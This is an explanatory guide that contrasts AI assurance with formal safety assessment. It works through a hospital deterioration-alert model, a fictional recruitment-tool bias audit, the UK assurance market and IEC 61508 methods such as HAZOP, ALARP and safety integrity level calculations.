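# AI assurance and formal safety assessment: what each covers and how to use them together

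## What the two activities are and why they are confused

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. It covers many concerns, including fairness, privacy, security, legal compliance and safety. Formal safety assessment is narrower. Engineers try to show, against set standards and acceptance criteria, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined use, and a body with the power to refuse approval decides whether they have succeeded.

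AI assurance and formal safety assessment overlap, because an assurance provider may look at safety, among other things. They also use many of the same terms. An organisation that has paid for one can therefore easily believe it has the other.

### One system, two sets of questions

One example comes from a hospital in Wigan, in north-west England. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that warns ward staff when a patient is getting worse. The model draws vital signs, laboratory results and indicators such as frailty from the electronic patient record, recalculates a risk score as new observations arrive, and shows an amber or red alert when the score crosses a threshold.

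Hospitals across NHS England use a simpler score, NEWS2, which adds up points for six vital signs and calls for an emergency response at 7 or above. In the Wigan data, only 16% of NEWS2 alerts at that level were correct, compared with 60% of the model's red alerts. Joshi and colleagues report that the model caught a comparable share of deteriorations. To spare staff needless alerts, they set both thresholds above the score at which the model performed about as well as NEWS2. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also leave a patient who is getting worse without an alert.

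An AI assurance provider would ask whether the model works equally well for patients of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, a study of a rival model, notes that developers had not tested most earlier scores in important subgroups. The provider would also ask whether the trust may lawfully use patient records in this way, whether a nurse can see why an alert has appeared, and who is accountable when the model is wrong.

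A safety engineer starts with a harm, such as a patient's death, and works backwards to how the model could contribute to it on a particular ward. One possible cause is missing data. For laboratory tests that many patients lacked, Joshi and colleagues filled in a normal value, assuming that clinicians had seen no reason to order the test. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it is wrong when someone forgot the test. Joshi and colleagues also carried the last reading forward when a new one was missing, so if the live system does the same, a patient whose observations stop may keep a reassuring score from hours before. Another possible cause is that staff may come to treat the absence of an alert as good news, although a threshold set high to avoid false alarms can miss a real deterioration. For each possible cause, the engineer asks how likely it is, how bad the outcome would be, what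 else would catch it (such as NEWS2 running alongside) and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) took this approach with the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. They defined four clinical hazards in sepsis care as part of assuring the system's safety.

The assurance provider and the safety engineer sometimes want the same number, though they will use it differently. If the model misses more deteriorations in one ethnic group, the assurance provider has found unfairness and the safety engineer has found a group at higher risk.

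### The basic terms

Most of the safety vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that the two main international standards organisations wrote for people who draft standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. AI assurance providers define harm more broadly, to include an unfair loan refusal or a leaked medical record even if nobody is hurt.

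A hazard is a potential source of harm. For a software system, it helps to think of a hazard as a state that can lead to harm, such as a ward screen that has stopped updating without alerting anyone. Statisticians use "hazard" for the rate at which an event occurs at a given time, as Joshi and colleagues do, so the word can be misunderstood when the two professions work together. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage.

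ISO/IEC defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so something can be safe and still carry some risk. The tolerable level is what society accepts in a given context, based on its current values, so it can change. ISO/IEC discourages using "safety" as an adjective, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because readers may take "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong. Test scores alone therefore cannot establish that a model is safe. Somebody must first determine what people will use it for, whom it could hurt, and how much risk is tolerable.

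Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. A safety function is an action that the system must perform to reach or keep a safe state. *Safety-Related System*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines the term as any system that carries out such functions. IEC (2022), an overview of the functional safety standard IEC 61508, gives the example of a valve that should open in 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. Engineers analyse hazards to determine what the valve must do and assess risk to determine how reliably it must do it. They express the required reliability as one of four safety integrity levels. The IEC's examples of safety-related systems include decision support tools whose errors affect safety. The ward model fits that description, although a nurse has to act on its warning.

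An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. An argument that the ward model treats ethnic groups equally would be an assurance case but not, on its own, a safety case. The terms are used loosely, however. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, gives the two names as alternatives for the same structure, and IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, from a British engineering institution, uses "assurance cases" when the subject is plainly safety. Dstl also insists that assurance guarantees nothing, and that a team that finds no evidence against its system probably has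 not looked hard enough.

The remaining terms concern who vouches for what. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, whether by testing, inspection, certification or other means. A supplier can assess its own product and issue a declaration. This still counts as the supplier's own assessment if an outside consultant does the work under the supplier's control, so an "external audit" mentioned in a sales brochure may not be independent. Certification requires an independent third party. In accreditation, an accreditation body attests that a certifier, laboratory or inspector is competent and impartial. In the UK that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). An AI system can be certified by an accredited body, but it cannot itself be accredited.

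A certificate does not by itself give a legal guarantee, and it covers only the written requirements. If those requirements omit the possibility that a data feed stops, the ward model can have a valid certificate and still fail when one does.

### Two origins

The word "assurance" came from accountancy and later spread to cyber security and quality management. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), a blog post by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), traces business audit to the checking of financial statements for material fraud or error, a practice that regulators later extended to tax and data protection. Impact assessment, another assurance method, began in public policy and social science. Bias audits developed from experiments in which sociologists sent out equally qualified CVs under white British and South Asian names.

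CDEI sorts these methods into compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, and risk assurance, in which an assessor investigates an open-ended question about how the system works and relies heavily on their own judgement. People use "audit" for both, so a buyer who hears that a model "passed an audit" should find out whether it was compared with a standard.

Safety assessment developed in response to accidents, and in industries where waiting for one was unacceptable. Cult of Sea's *Formal Safety Assessment (FSA)*, on a website for seafarers, gives a rough chronology: probabilistic assessment in the nuclear industry in the 1960s, quantified risk analysis in chemicals in the 1970s, safety cases for offshore platforms in the 1980s, and shipping in the 1990s. Aviation and the railways learned from their own disasters. In 1988, an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North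 Sea platform, killed 167 people. *Formal Safety Assessment*, a page by the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, cites the disaster as part of the reason for the method the agency now uses.

Accidents also changed what engineers look for. In the 1970s, by the IEC's account, designers worried mainly about hardware that wears out at random. As systems grew more complex, they had to pay much more attention to systematic failures such as wrong specifications, software errors and botched modifications. The overview cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, and more than 60% of the failures were present before the system entered service. The sample is small, but the findings help explain why a safety assessor who receives impressive test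 results will still ask how the developer arrived at the requirements.

### The two compared

| | AI assurance | Formal safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does this system deserve trust, and in which respects? | Is this system acceptably safe for this use in this environment? |
| Harms counted | Injury and damage, and also unfair treatment, loss of privacy and similar wrongs | Injury to people, damage to property or the environment |
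| Object examined | Data, a model, a whole system, or the organisation's governance of it | The system in use, with the equipment, people and procedures around it |
| Acceptance criterion | Varies: a benchmark, a standard, a law or the client's own judgement | Tolerable risk, under criteria that a standard or regulator sets |
| Who decides | Usually the client, after reading the provider's findings | A regulator, certifier or other body entitled to refuse |
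| Legal force | Mostly voluntary, though the law requires some checks, such as data protection impact assessments | Often compulsory, but the strength of the duty varies by sector |
| What happens on failure | Findings to put right, or no certificate; the client can often go ahead anyway | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal of approval; where the law requires approval, the system stays out of use |

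The right-hand column describes the strong form, and real regimes fall short of it in places, as with health software in England. The NHS has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" these standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since created powers to impose a duty to comply, and since February 2026 those powers can also cover IT suppliers, but the standards must be revised before the powers apply to them. The NHS standards directory lists the manufacturers' standard, NHS England's *Clinical risk management* (2018), as active, and gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of a consultation on improving both standards. Focus groups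 for the review considered the current compliance checks insufficient and asked for clearer consequences.

Some suppliers, however, do need formal approval. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements call for them to submit a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. Once they pass this and the related assessments, NHS England's Clinical Safety Group issues a Clinical Authority to Release. Even a thorough assurance report on the ward model's fairness would not replace those documents.

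### Four confusions

People with a background in computer science tend to read "formal" as "mathematical". The word does have that sense in "formal verification", which establishes, often by proof, whether a system satisfies specific requirements. Both the UK government and CDEI list formal verification as a technique of AI assurance, though a newcomer would expect it to fall under formal safety assessment. In "formal safety assessment", the word refers to procedure and authority, and an assessment can succeed without any mathematical proof. A proof can be excellent evidence in a safety case, but it has limits. The Wigan team set the red threshold at a score of 80. A programmer might prove that the software always shows a red alert above that score, but this wouldn't establish whether 80 was the right number.

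Safety and security are also easy to confuse, and in Chinese the word *anquan* commonly means both. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), separates them with a formula from the assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. Zhao concedes that this is a rule of thumb, but it sorts most cases. One problem can also turn into the other. In Zhao's example, an attacker installs a false software update in an automated vehicle and changes the threshold at which it perceives objects. This security breach defeats the vehicle's safety case, even though the case covered every hazard its writers had identified. A review that leaves security to another department will miss the problem.

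"AI safety" has another meaning in debates about the most advanced general-purpose models, where it usually refers to dangerous capabilities, deliberate misuse and loss of human control. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate risks from such models, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute, with a focus on national security and criminal misuse. Safety engineers apply the word "safety" to a deployed system with a known use, known surroundings and an owner for each risk. Zhao distinguishes "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and argues that assurance should concentrate on safe use. That is clearly right for the ward model. But a general-purpose model may end up in thousands of different uses, so it fits the engineering definition badly, and developers have to deal with that when they try to write safety arguments for such models.

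"Formal Safety Assessment", capitalized and often shortened to FSA, is the name of a particular method in shipping. Haugen and Kristiansen, in *Formal Safety Assessment*, note that other industries, including nuclear, use the same phrase for systematic, risk-based assessment in general. The IMO's version has five steps: identify the hazards, assess the risks, devise options for controlling them, compare the costs and benefits of each option, and make recommendations to decision-makers. The UK proposed it in 1993, and the IMO approved guidelines in 2002. *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), a paper by IACS, the international association of ship classification societies, counts more than 15 studies since then, on subjects such as bulk carriers and fires on passenger ferries.

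The maritime method differs in its purpose, which is to help governments decide which rules all ships of a type should follow. It produces advice about regulation and is not used to accept or reject an individual ship, let alone an AI system. Anyone outside shipping who writes "an FSA" into a contract should therefore name the standard that applies and the body that will accept or refuse the result.

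## What AI assurance covers and how an exercise is run

The UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote *Introduction to AI assurance* for readers new to the subject. The guide deals with concepts more than technical detail, so a buyer can learn from it what kinds of work exist but will need other documents to run a test.

The guide sets out three steps: measure, evaluate and communicate. A team first gathers information about how a system performs in different settings, along with its design documents and records of how the organisation manages it. The team then works out the system's risks and effects, for example by comparing its findings with benchmarks in standards or regulators' guidance. Finally, it shares the results with colleagues in a report or dashboard, or tells the public what it has checked. In the longer term, communication may include certification.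 DSIT stresses the benchmarks, writing that "without standards we have advice, not assurance." By that test, much of what firms now sell as AI assurance is advice, because the standards are still immature.

### Objects and techniques

An assurance team can examine training data, models, systems and the broader operational context. Training data is the information a system learns from. A model is what the learning produces, such as GPT-4. A system is the product people use, such as ChatGPT, and may contain several models. The broader operational context covers how an organisation deploys the system, whom it affects, and how liability is divided between users and organisations. For a tool that screens job applications, the four would be the past applications, the model that scores new ones, the software that applies a cut-off, and the personnel department's use of that software, including whether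 recruiters read the applications it rejects.

The UK government lists six techniques and illustrates each with a short case.

| Technique | What the assessor does | What the client gets | Illustrative case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Collects possible risks from staff in workshops and questionnaires, then quantifies them | An internal report and plans to reduce the risks | An education platform that wants to personalise videos |
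| Impact assessment | Works through likely effects on the environment, equality, human rights and data protection | A report with remedies for harmful effects | A waste company automating its sorting |
| Bias audit | Measures inputs and outputs for unfair differences | Findings and recommendations for the developers | A company sifting job applicants |
| Compliance audit | Compares practice with internal policies, regulations and law | An account of how far the company complies in each market | A manufacturer planning to sell overseas |
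| Conformity assessment | Tests, inspects or certifies against specified requirements | Often a certificate, which can expire | A technology company certifying its products |
| Formal verification | Checks, often by mathematical proof, whether a system satisfies stated requirements | A report of errors and risk factors | A bank updating a mortgage model |

The cases contain no data, and one of them overstates what formal verification can do. DSIT writes that formal verification ensures the bank will find any potential risks or errors before it uses the model. But a proof cannot show that the requirements are right, as with the ward model's alert threshold.

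DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, an online collection of case studies, adds performance testing, certification and impact evaluation, which is an impact assessment done after the system is in use. It also matches techniques to stages of a system's life. For example, a bias audit can start once development begins. DSIT warns that including a case study does not mean it endorses the technique or the firm behind it.

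Buyers know some of these techniques much better than others. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study of the UK market, surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Of these, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with performance testing, but 62% were familiar with bias audits and 35% with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to provoke harmful outputs. A client may ask for "a risk assessment" because it is the only technique they have heard of.

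### Commissioning an exercise

The guide's recruitment case suggests an order for the work. An outside auditor first agrees the scope with the company's staff, then obtains data and access, and then measures which applicants pass the initial screening. The auditor finds that the tool favours applicants from a certain area, and home address may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. The case has no figures, so the employer and numbers below are fictional.

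Suppose an employer receives 1,800 applications for supervisor posts at a depot, and a bought-in tool selects which ones a recruiter will read. The employer first chooses the claim it wants checked. "The tool is fair" is too vague to test, so the employer could instead use "The tool passes white and Black applicants at similar rates for this post", which also makes clear that the audit will not cover disability or any other job. The claim also determines which auditor to hire. One practitioner interviewed for a 2025 study of the profession said that the skills needed depend on the claims to be verified and the evidence available.

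The next step is to choose a benchmark. For a bias audit, the UK government points to international standards on what "bias" means, how to measure it and how to manage an organisation that uses AI. It also asks the hardest question, "Is some bias acceptable?", which the employer will have to answer for itself. One option is a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines, which treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. British law has no fixed ratio. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. The employer in this example adopts four-fifths as a trigger for investigation and writes that down before anyone sees the results, so nobody can move the threshold afterwards.

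The employer must then agree access with the assessor, but may be unable to grant much because the tool belongs to a supplier. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists what an assessor may need: the system's intended functions and limits, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, how it is monitored and updated, and governance documents. Access can range from documents alone to the inner workings of the model. An auditor can measure a gap in outcomes between ethnic groups using only the tool's decisions and the applicants' ethnicity, but explaining the gap also requires knowing what information the tool used. The best time to secure this access is before signing the purchase contract.

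The same negotiation should cover independence. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls an assessor under contract to the client "second-party" and keeps "third-party" for reviewers with no such contract. But the UK government, in its roadmap, uses "third-party" for firms that clients hire. Anyone who reads that a tool has had a third-party audit should therefore ask who paid for it.

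The auditor now tests the tool and gets these results.

| Where applicants live | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed |
|---|---|---|
| Near the depot | 400 of 800 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Elsewhere | 80 of 400 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| All | 480 of 1,200 (40%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |

The overall pass rate was 25% for Black applicants and 40% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.625, which is well below four-fifths. With this many applications, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the tool had passed 16 of 40 white applicants and 5 of 20 Black applicants, the percentages would have been the same, but the gap could easily have been due to chance.

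The rows above the total show where the gap comes from. The tool treats white and Black applicants from the same area alike, and it may never have received anyone's ethnicity. But it gives a strong advantage to people who live near the depot, most of whom are white. The supplier could truthfully report equal treatment within each area while the employer was turning away Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants. Which of these results becomes the main finding depends on the choice of claim and benchmark.

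A useful report would give both results, the number of applicants, the dates, the version of the tool and the limits of the test. In the blog post *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, Crick (2026) notes that a prospective user needs to understand the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far they apply elsewhere. For example, the same tool could produce a different gap at a depot in another town. Readers outside the company may want much less detail. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups judged technology by shortcuts such as familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks, although they wanted more information about high-risk uses.

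Finally, the employer has to act. It might ask whether living nearby has any bearing on the job and, if not, have the supplier remove the address and run the sift again. If the tool then passes 432 white applicants (36%) and 198 Black applicants (33%), the ratio rises to about 0.92. The auditor should still check whether another field, such as the applicant's school, carries some of the same information. The UK government also recommends redress for people already affected, through a simple, effective appeals process. If the tool had passed Black applicants at the white applicants' original rate, 240 would have reached a recruiter instead of 150.

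Those 90 people lost a chance at a job, and the employer may have broken the law, but nobody was in physical danger. A safety assessment looks for ways the tool could injure someone, so even a careful one would have missed the problem. The audit, in turn, would not have shown whether the forklift trucks at the depot were safe.

The employer can also ignore the report, though a tribunal or regulator might look into this later. Some places require the audit itself. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, according to Groves and colleagues.

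### Safety in the guide

The guide covers safety through the five principles of the UK's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, where it is one part of the first principle, "Safety, Security and Robustness". Under this principle, AI systems should "function in a robust, secure and safe way", and organisations should continually identify, assess and manage risks. The other four principles are transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge a harmful decision. The government left existing regulators to interpret all five for their own sectors.

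After the list of techniques, the UK government's guide describes safe and secure data and systems as "a key baseline requirement of AI assurance". The word "baseline" suggests that a team should establish safety before, or at least alongside, the rest of the work, but the guide does not explain how. The only help it offers at that point is from the National Cyber Security Centre, including Cyber Essentials, a certification for basic defences against cyber attack. Those resources address security, so a company could hold the certificate without knowing whether its warehouse robot can crush someone's hand.

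The guide doesn't describe how to identify hazards, decide what level of risk is tolerable or obtain a safety approval. Only one of its worked cases, the education platform, mentions safety, which is considered along with reputation, revenue and effects on users. DSIT reminds organisations to follow industry-specific regulation, which contains many formal safety duties. But the guide never says that a formal safety assessment is a separate exercise, so readers have to infer this from what it omits. Someone commissioning assurance for a system that could injure people should treat the reminder about regulation as a prompt to arrange a formal safety assessment separately.

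### The market and its weaknesses

In the roadmap, published in September 2025, the UK government put the number of companies in the UK's AI assurance market at 524 and their gross value added, the value they contribute to the economy, at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Those figures come from DSIT's market study, which breaks down the companies as follows:

- 225 AI developers
- 182 diversified firms, for which assurance is one business among several
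- 84 specialists in AI assurance, up from 17 in a 2023 study
- 33 companies that use AI and assure it in-house

The headline figure can mislead a buyer looking for an independent assessor, because AI developers form the largest group and the products on sale include training and advice as well as tests of systems. The specialists account for roughly £0.36 billion of the total. The roadmap puts the number of UK-based assurance firms at 161. Its forecast of more than £18.8 billion by 2035 depends on removing barriers to AI adoption, while the market study's figure of £6.53 billion assumes that recent growth will continue.

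Quality is the most serious weakness in AI assurance. The UK government found that buyers could not easily judge how good the existing certifications were, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. Accreditation will not solve this problem for every supplier, because UKAS cannot accredit firms that sell assurance as a service, since it may also review the work of those firms' clients. As evidence that tools can also be poor, the roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report as suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. This slightly overstates the finding, because in DSIT's earlier account the figure covered tools that mention or recommend such metrics as well as those that incorporate them.

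Assessors also struggle to get information. Some clients fear exposing trade secrets, some do not know what an assessor needs and so risk handing over too much, and some have never recorded the information in a usable form. The roadmap suggests secure computing environments where assessors can examine a system without taking data away, and cites a pilot by the AI Security Institute, the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. It also suggests transparency standards and government-backed guidelines on what clients should share. Guidelines are probably the cheapest of these, but a client can ignore them. A buyer can do more by writing the assessor's access into the supplier's contract.

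Immature standards make both problems worse. Without an agreed measure, assessors have nothing firm to test against, and clients cannot compare assessors who chose different measures. More standards would help, although some practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues felt that standards can narrow an assessment and limit what it achieves. Groves and colleagues recommend general standards, supplemented by specific ones for particular types of system and use.

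### Plans for a profession

The government considered three ways to raise quality: certify or register individual professionals, certify the processes they use, or accredit their firms. Its roadmap excludes the certification of AI products. Even if the whole plan succeeds, a buyer of a recruitment tool will know more about who tested it and how, but the tool itself will not carry an official certification.

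The UK government chose to start with individuals because certifying processes looked slow and expensive. In cyber security, Common Criteria certification took an average of six months to a year, and the cost led many firms to opt out. A certificate could also give the impression that experts agree on a method when they do not, and make the method harder to update. Accreditation has made some progress. In September 2025, UKAS reported that seven certification bodies were close to completing a pilot for ISO/IEC 42001, but this standard covers how organisations manage AI, not whether a particular system works.

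DSIT convened the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium, whose members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the main things the consortium should produce in its first year: a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and a statement of the information assessors need. The consortium should also make recommendations on data standards and on how to develop the profession. techUK, the technology trade association that runs the consortium's industry group, says auditors are likely to be the first to get a certification scheme (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026).

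By late September 2026 the consortium was still working on the code, the skills framework and the map of information needs, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a meeting to review progress. The programme also notes that the sector still has no professional body to set and uphold standards.

It may not be possible to build a profession quickly. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who broadly agreed that assurance should establish whether systems and the claims about them deserve trust. But their descriptions of the work varied so much that the researchers could not identify a coherent set of activities. Some with experience in fields such as finance wanted to reserve "audit" for a precisely defined exercise with known consequences, while others used it as shorthand with clients. Fifteen people cannot represent a whole industry, but the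 disagreement matters because an examiner has to know what a candidate should be able to do.

The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical, legal and risk management knowledge, and that one person is unlikely to have deep expertise in all three. They preferred teams of specialists. A scheme to certify individuals doesn't fit well with that preference, which may be why Groves and colleagues propose certification in separate tracks. They also found disagreement over who should issue certificates, and concluded that certification is "not a silver bullet". The UK government shares some of this caution, and wrote that setting up a regulated industry body immediately might be premature. In the meantime, a buyer would do better to ask for the names and experience of the people doing the work than to rely on a credential.

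The roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. Most of the visible activity has centred on the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice, records a four-year award to NPL of £10.5 million before VAT. DSIT made the award without competition, saying there was no reasonable alternative supplier. NPL describes the centre as a cornerstone of the fund. If the fund is paying for the contract, little remains for anyone else. techUK's September programme still described the fund as about to open for applications.

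The contract began in April 2026 and requires at least three research outputs a year. In September, NPL issued a call for evidence, open until 9 October, to help it decide which testing problems to tackle first. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists the opening event for 10 November. An employer auditing a recruitment tool in late 2026 therefore still had to choose and defend its own measure of fairness.

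## What a formal safety assessment covers and how it is run

A company that wants to run dangerous equipment must follow standards for showing that the equipment is safe enough, and somebody else can reject the result. The company has less freedom than an employer has when auditing a recruitment tool, because the employer can choose its own measure of fairness.

A formal safety assessment follows much the same order in most industries. A team defines the system, identifies hazards, estimates how severe and frequent the harm could be, and compares the risk with what is tolerable. It then decides which safety functions the system needs and how reliable they must be, builds and checks them, and writes a safety case. Independent assessors examine the work, someone with authority accepts or rejects it, and the operator monitors the system in use.

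IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, divides this work into 16 phases, from first concept to decommissioning. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains the phases using a vessel that separates gas from liquid in a processing plant. British defence contractors follow the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), better known as Def Stan 00-056, which covers anything from a pump to a ship.

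### Defining the system and finding hazards

The team starts by drawing a boundary around what it will assess. In Lundteigen's example, the boundary contains the vessel and the control system that keeps its liquid at the right level. Safety devices stay outside for now because the team does not yet know which ones it needs. A boundary can be too narrow. For example, someone who studies a ship's propeller without its engine will miss dangers that arise from how the two interact.

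Under Def Stan 00-056, a contractor must also define the application, the environment and any neighbouring systems, including planned ones. Equipment can work as designed and still hurt someone in a new setting, so contractors must consider the unwanted effects of normal functions as well as failures, human error and cyber attack.

A common way to find hazards is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A facilitator brings together people who know the design, operation and maintenance of the plant, and a scribe takes notes. They divide the plant into sections. For each section they combine a property, such as flow, pressure or level, with a guideword, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", to describe a deviation, such as "no flow". Then they ask whether that deviation could happen, what would cause it, what it would lead to and what would stop it.

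| Property and guideword | Possible cause | Possible consequence | Existing protection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, more | The outlet control valve closes unexpectedly | The vessel bursts and its contents explode | Pressure control, automatic closing of the inlet valve, mechanical relief valve | Have operators respond to an alarm; calculate whether the vessel needs more protection |
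| Level, more | The level sensor reads too low | Liquid enters the gas pipe and damages a compressor | None yet | Add a separate high-level alarm |
| Level, less | The liquid outlet valve sticks open | High-pressure gas escapes into equipment that cannot hold it | None yet | Add a valve that shuts when the level is low |

The row on pressure comes from Lundteigen, and the rows on level apply the same method. The guidewords prompt the team to consider deviations that nobody would otherwise have raised. HAZOP also works for data flows. If a team applied "no" to the observations that feed the Wigan ward model, it would soon identify the case of a patient whose score stays reassuring because nobody has taken new readings.

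HAZOP tends to consider one deviation at a time, so it can miss accidents that need several, and it relies on the right people taking part. Def Stan 00-056 lets the contractor use any method it can justify. The contractor may instead choose System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe control actions rather than the failed parts that other methods look for. Whatever the method, the contractor records each hazard in a hazard log, with its causes, the accidents it could lead to and the state of its controls, and keeps the log up to date.

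### How much risk is tolerable

The team next estimates how severe and how frequent each accident could be, in numbers if possible and otherwise on a scale. Lundteigen scores excess pressure at 5 out of 5 for both, which means multiple deaths and a frequency of once to several times a year. The frequency must refer to the valve closing, because a plant that exploded every year would not be kept running. A team should write down which event each score describes, or a reader may combine the frequency of one event with the severity of another.

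These estimates mean little without a criterion to judge them against, which may come from a regulator, an industry or the company itself. The offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. For a single cause, such as excess pressure, the limit is typically once in 100,000 years. Def Stan 00-056 covers only harm to people, including psychological injury, so damage to property or the environment counts only if it puts people at risk.

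In Britain, meeting a numerical limit is not enough. Risk must also be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three bands:

- If a risk is intolerable, the organisation must reduce it whatever the cost.
- If a risk is broadly acceptable, following current codes and good practice can be enough.
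- If a risk lies between the two, the organisation must follow good practice and also take any further measure, unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

Suppose adding a second pressure sensor to a vessel would cost £20,000 and reduce the annual chance of a death from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. Over the vessel's 20-year life, the sensor would prevent an expected 0.00018 deaths. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £360, and the company could reasonably leave the sensor out. But if the sensor reduced the annual chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the benefit would be £36,000 and the company would have to fit it. The company might also have to fit a sensor costing £50,000, because a cost can exceed the benefit without being grossly disproportionate.

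Lundteigen concedes that it can be hard to say where gross disproportion begins, and gives a rule of thumb that organisations should spend more when a risk is close to the intolerable band. Standards help settle what counts as good practice. According to Ladkin (2008), the HSE used IEC 61508 to measure whether a safety-critical system had met the ALARP test. In defence, only an "accountable person", someone with the power to make executive safety decisions, can judge that a risk is tolerable and ALARP. A contractor can supply the evidence but cannot make the judgement.

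### Safety functions and integrity levels

Defence contractors must first try to eliminate a hazard, then to substitute something less dangerous, and only then to add engineering controls such as safety functions. Procedures, protective clothing and monitoring come after these. The plant in the example exists to process explosive gas, so the team cannot eliminate the hazard. The team instead adds a safety function in which a sensor detects high pressure and a controller closes the inlet valve.

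IEC 61508 grades such functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously. Lundteigen gives the limits as follows.

| Safety integrity level | Low demand: average probability of failure each time the function is needed | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to below 0.00000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 0.00000001 to below 0.0000001 |
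| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 0.0000001 to below 0.000001 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 0.000001 to below 0.00001 |

Low demand means the function has to act less than once a year on average, as an emergency shutdown might, and high demand means once a year or more. In continuous operation, the function runs all the time as part of normal working, as in much railway signalling, so a failure rate per hour makes more sense than a probability per demand.

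A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a particular safety function, not to a whole product. A supplier may hold a "SIL 3 certificate" for a controller, but the function also needs a sensor and a valve, and it will not achieve SIL 3 if either is too unreliable.

To find the level for the vessel, suppose the company will tolerate a fatal burst no more than once in 100,000 years. The outlet valve closes unexpectedly once every two years, which is a demand rate of 0.5 a year, and the mechanical relief valve fails one time in ten. People die only if the outlet valve closes, the relief valve fails and the safety function also fails. Therefore:

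0.5 × 0.1 × required probability of failure = 0.00001

required probability of failure = 0.00001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.0002

The function may fail no more than once in 5,000 demands. That lies between 0.0001 and 0.001, so the team needs SIL 3.

The calculation cautiously assumes that every burst kills someone. It also assumes that the two barriers fail independently, which may not be true. If the same deposits could block both the relief valve and the inlet valve, the team could not just multiply the probabilities. With no credit for the relief valve, the required probability of failure would be 0.00002, which is SIL 4. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, so the team would probably add another barrier or redesign the vessel. The company must also add up the risk from every cause of a burst. If there are ten causes, it cannot allow each the full 1 in 100,000.

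Teams do not always have numbers this good, so Part 5 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes both qualitative and quantitative ways of choosing a level, with the choice of method depending on the industry and the circumstances.

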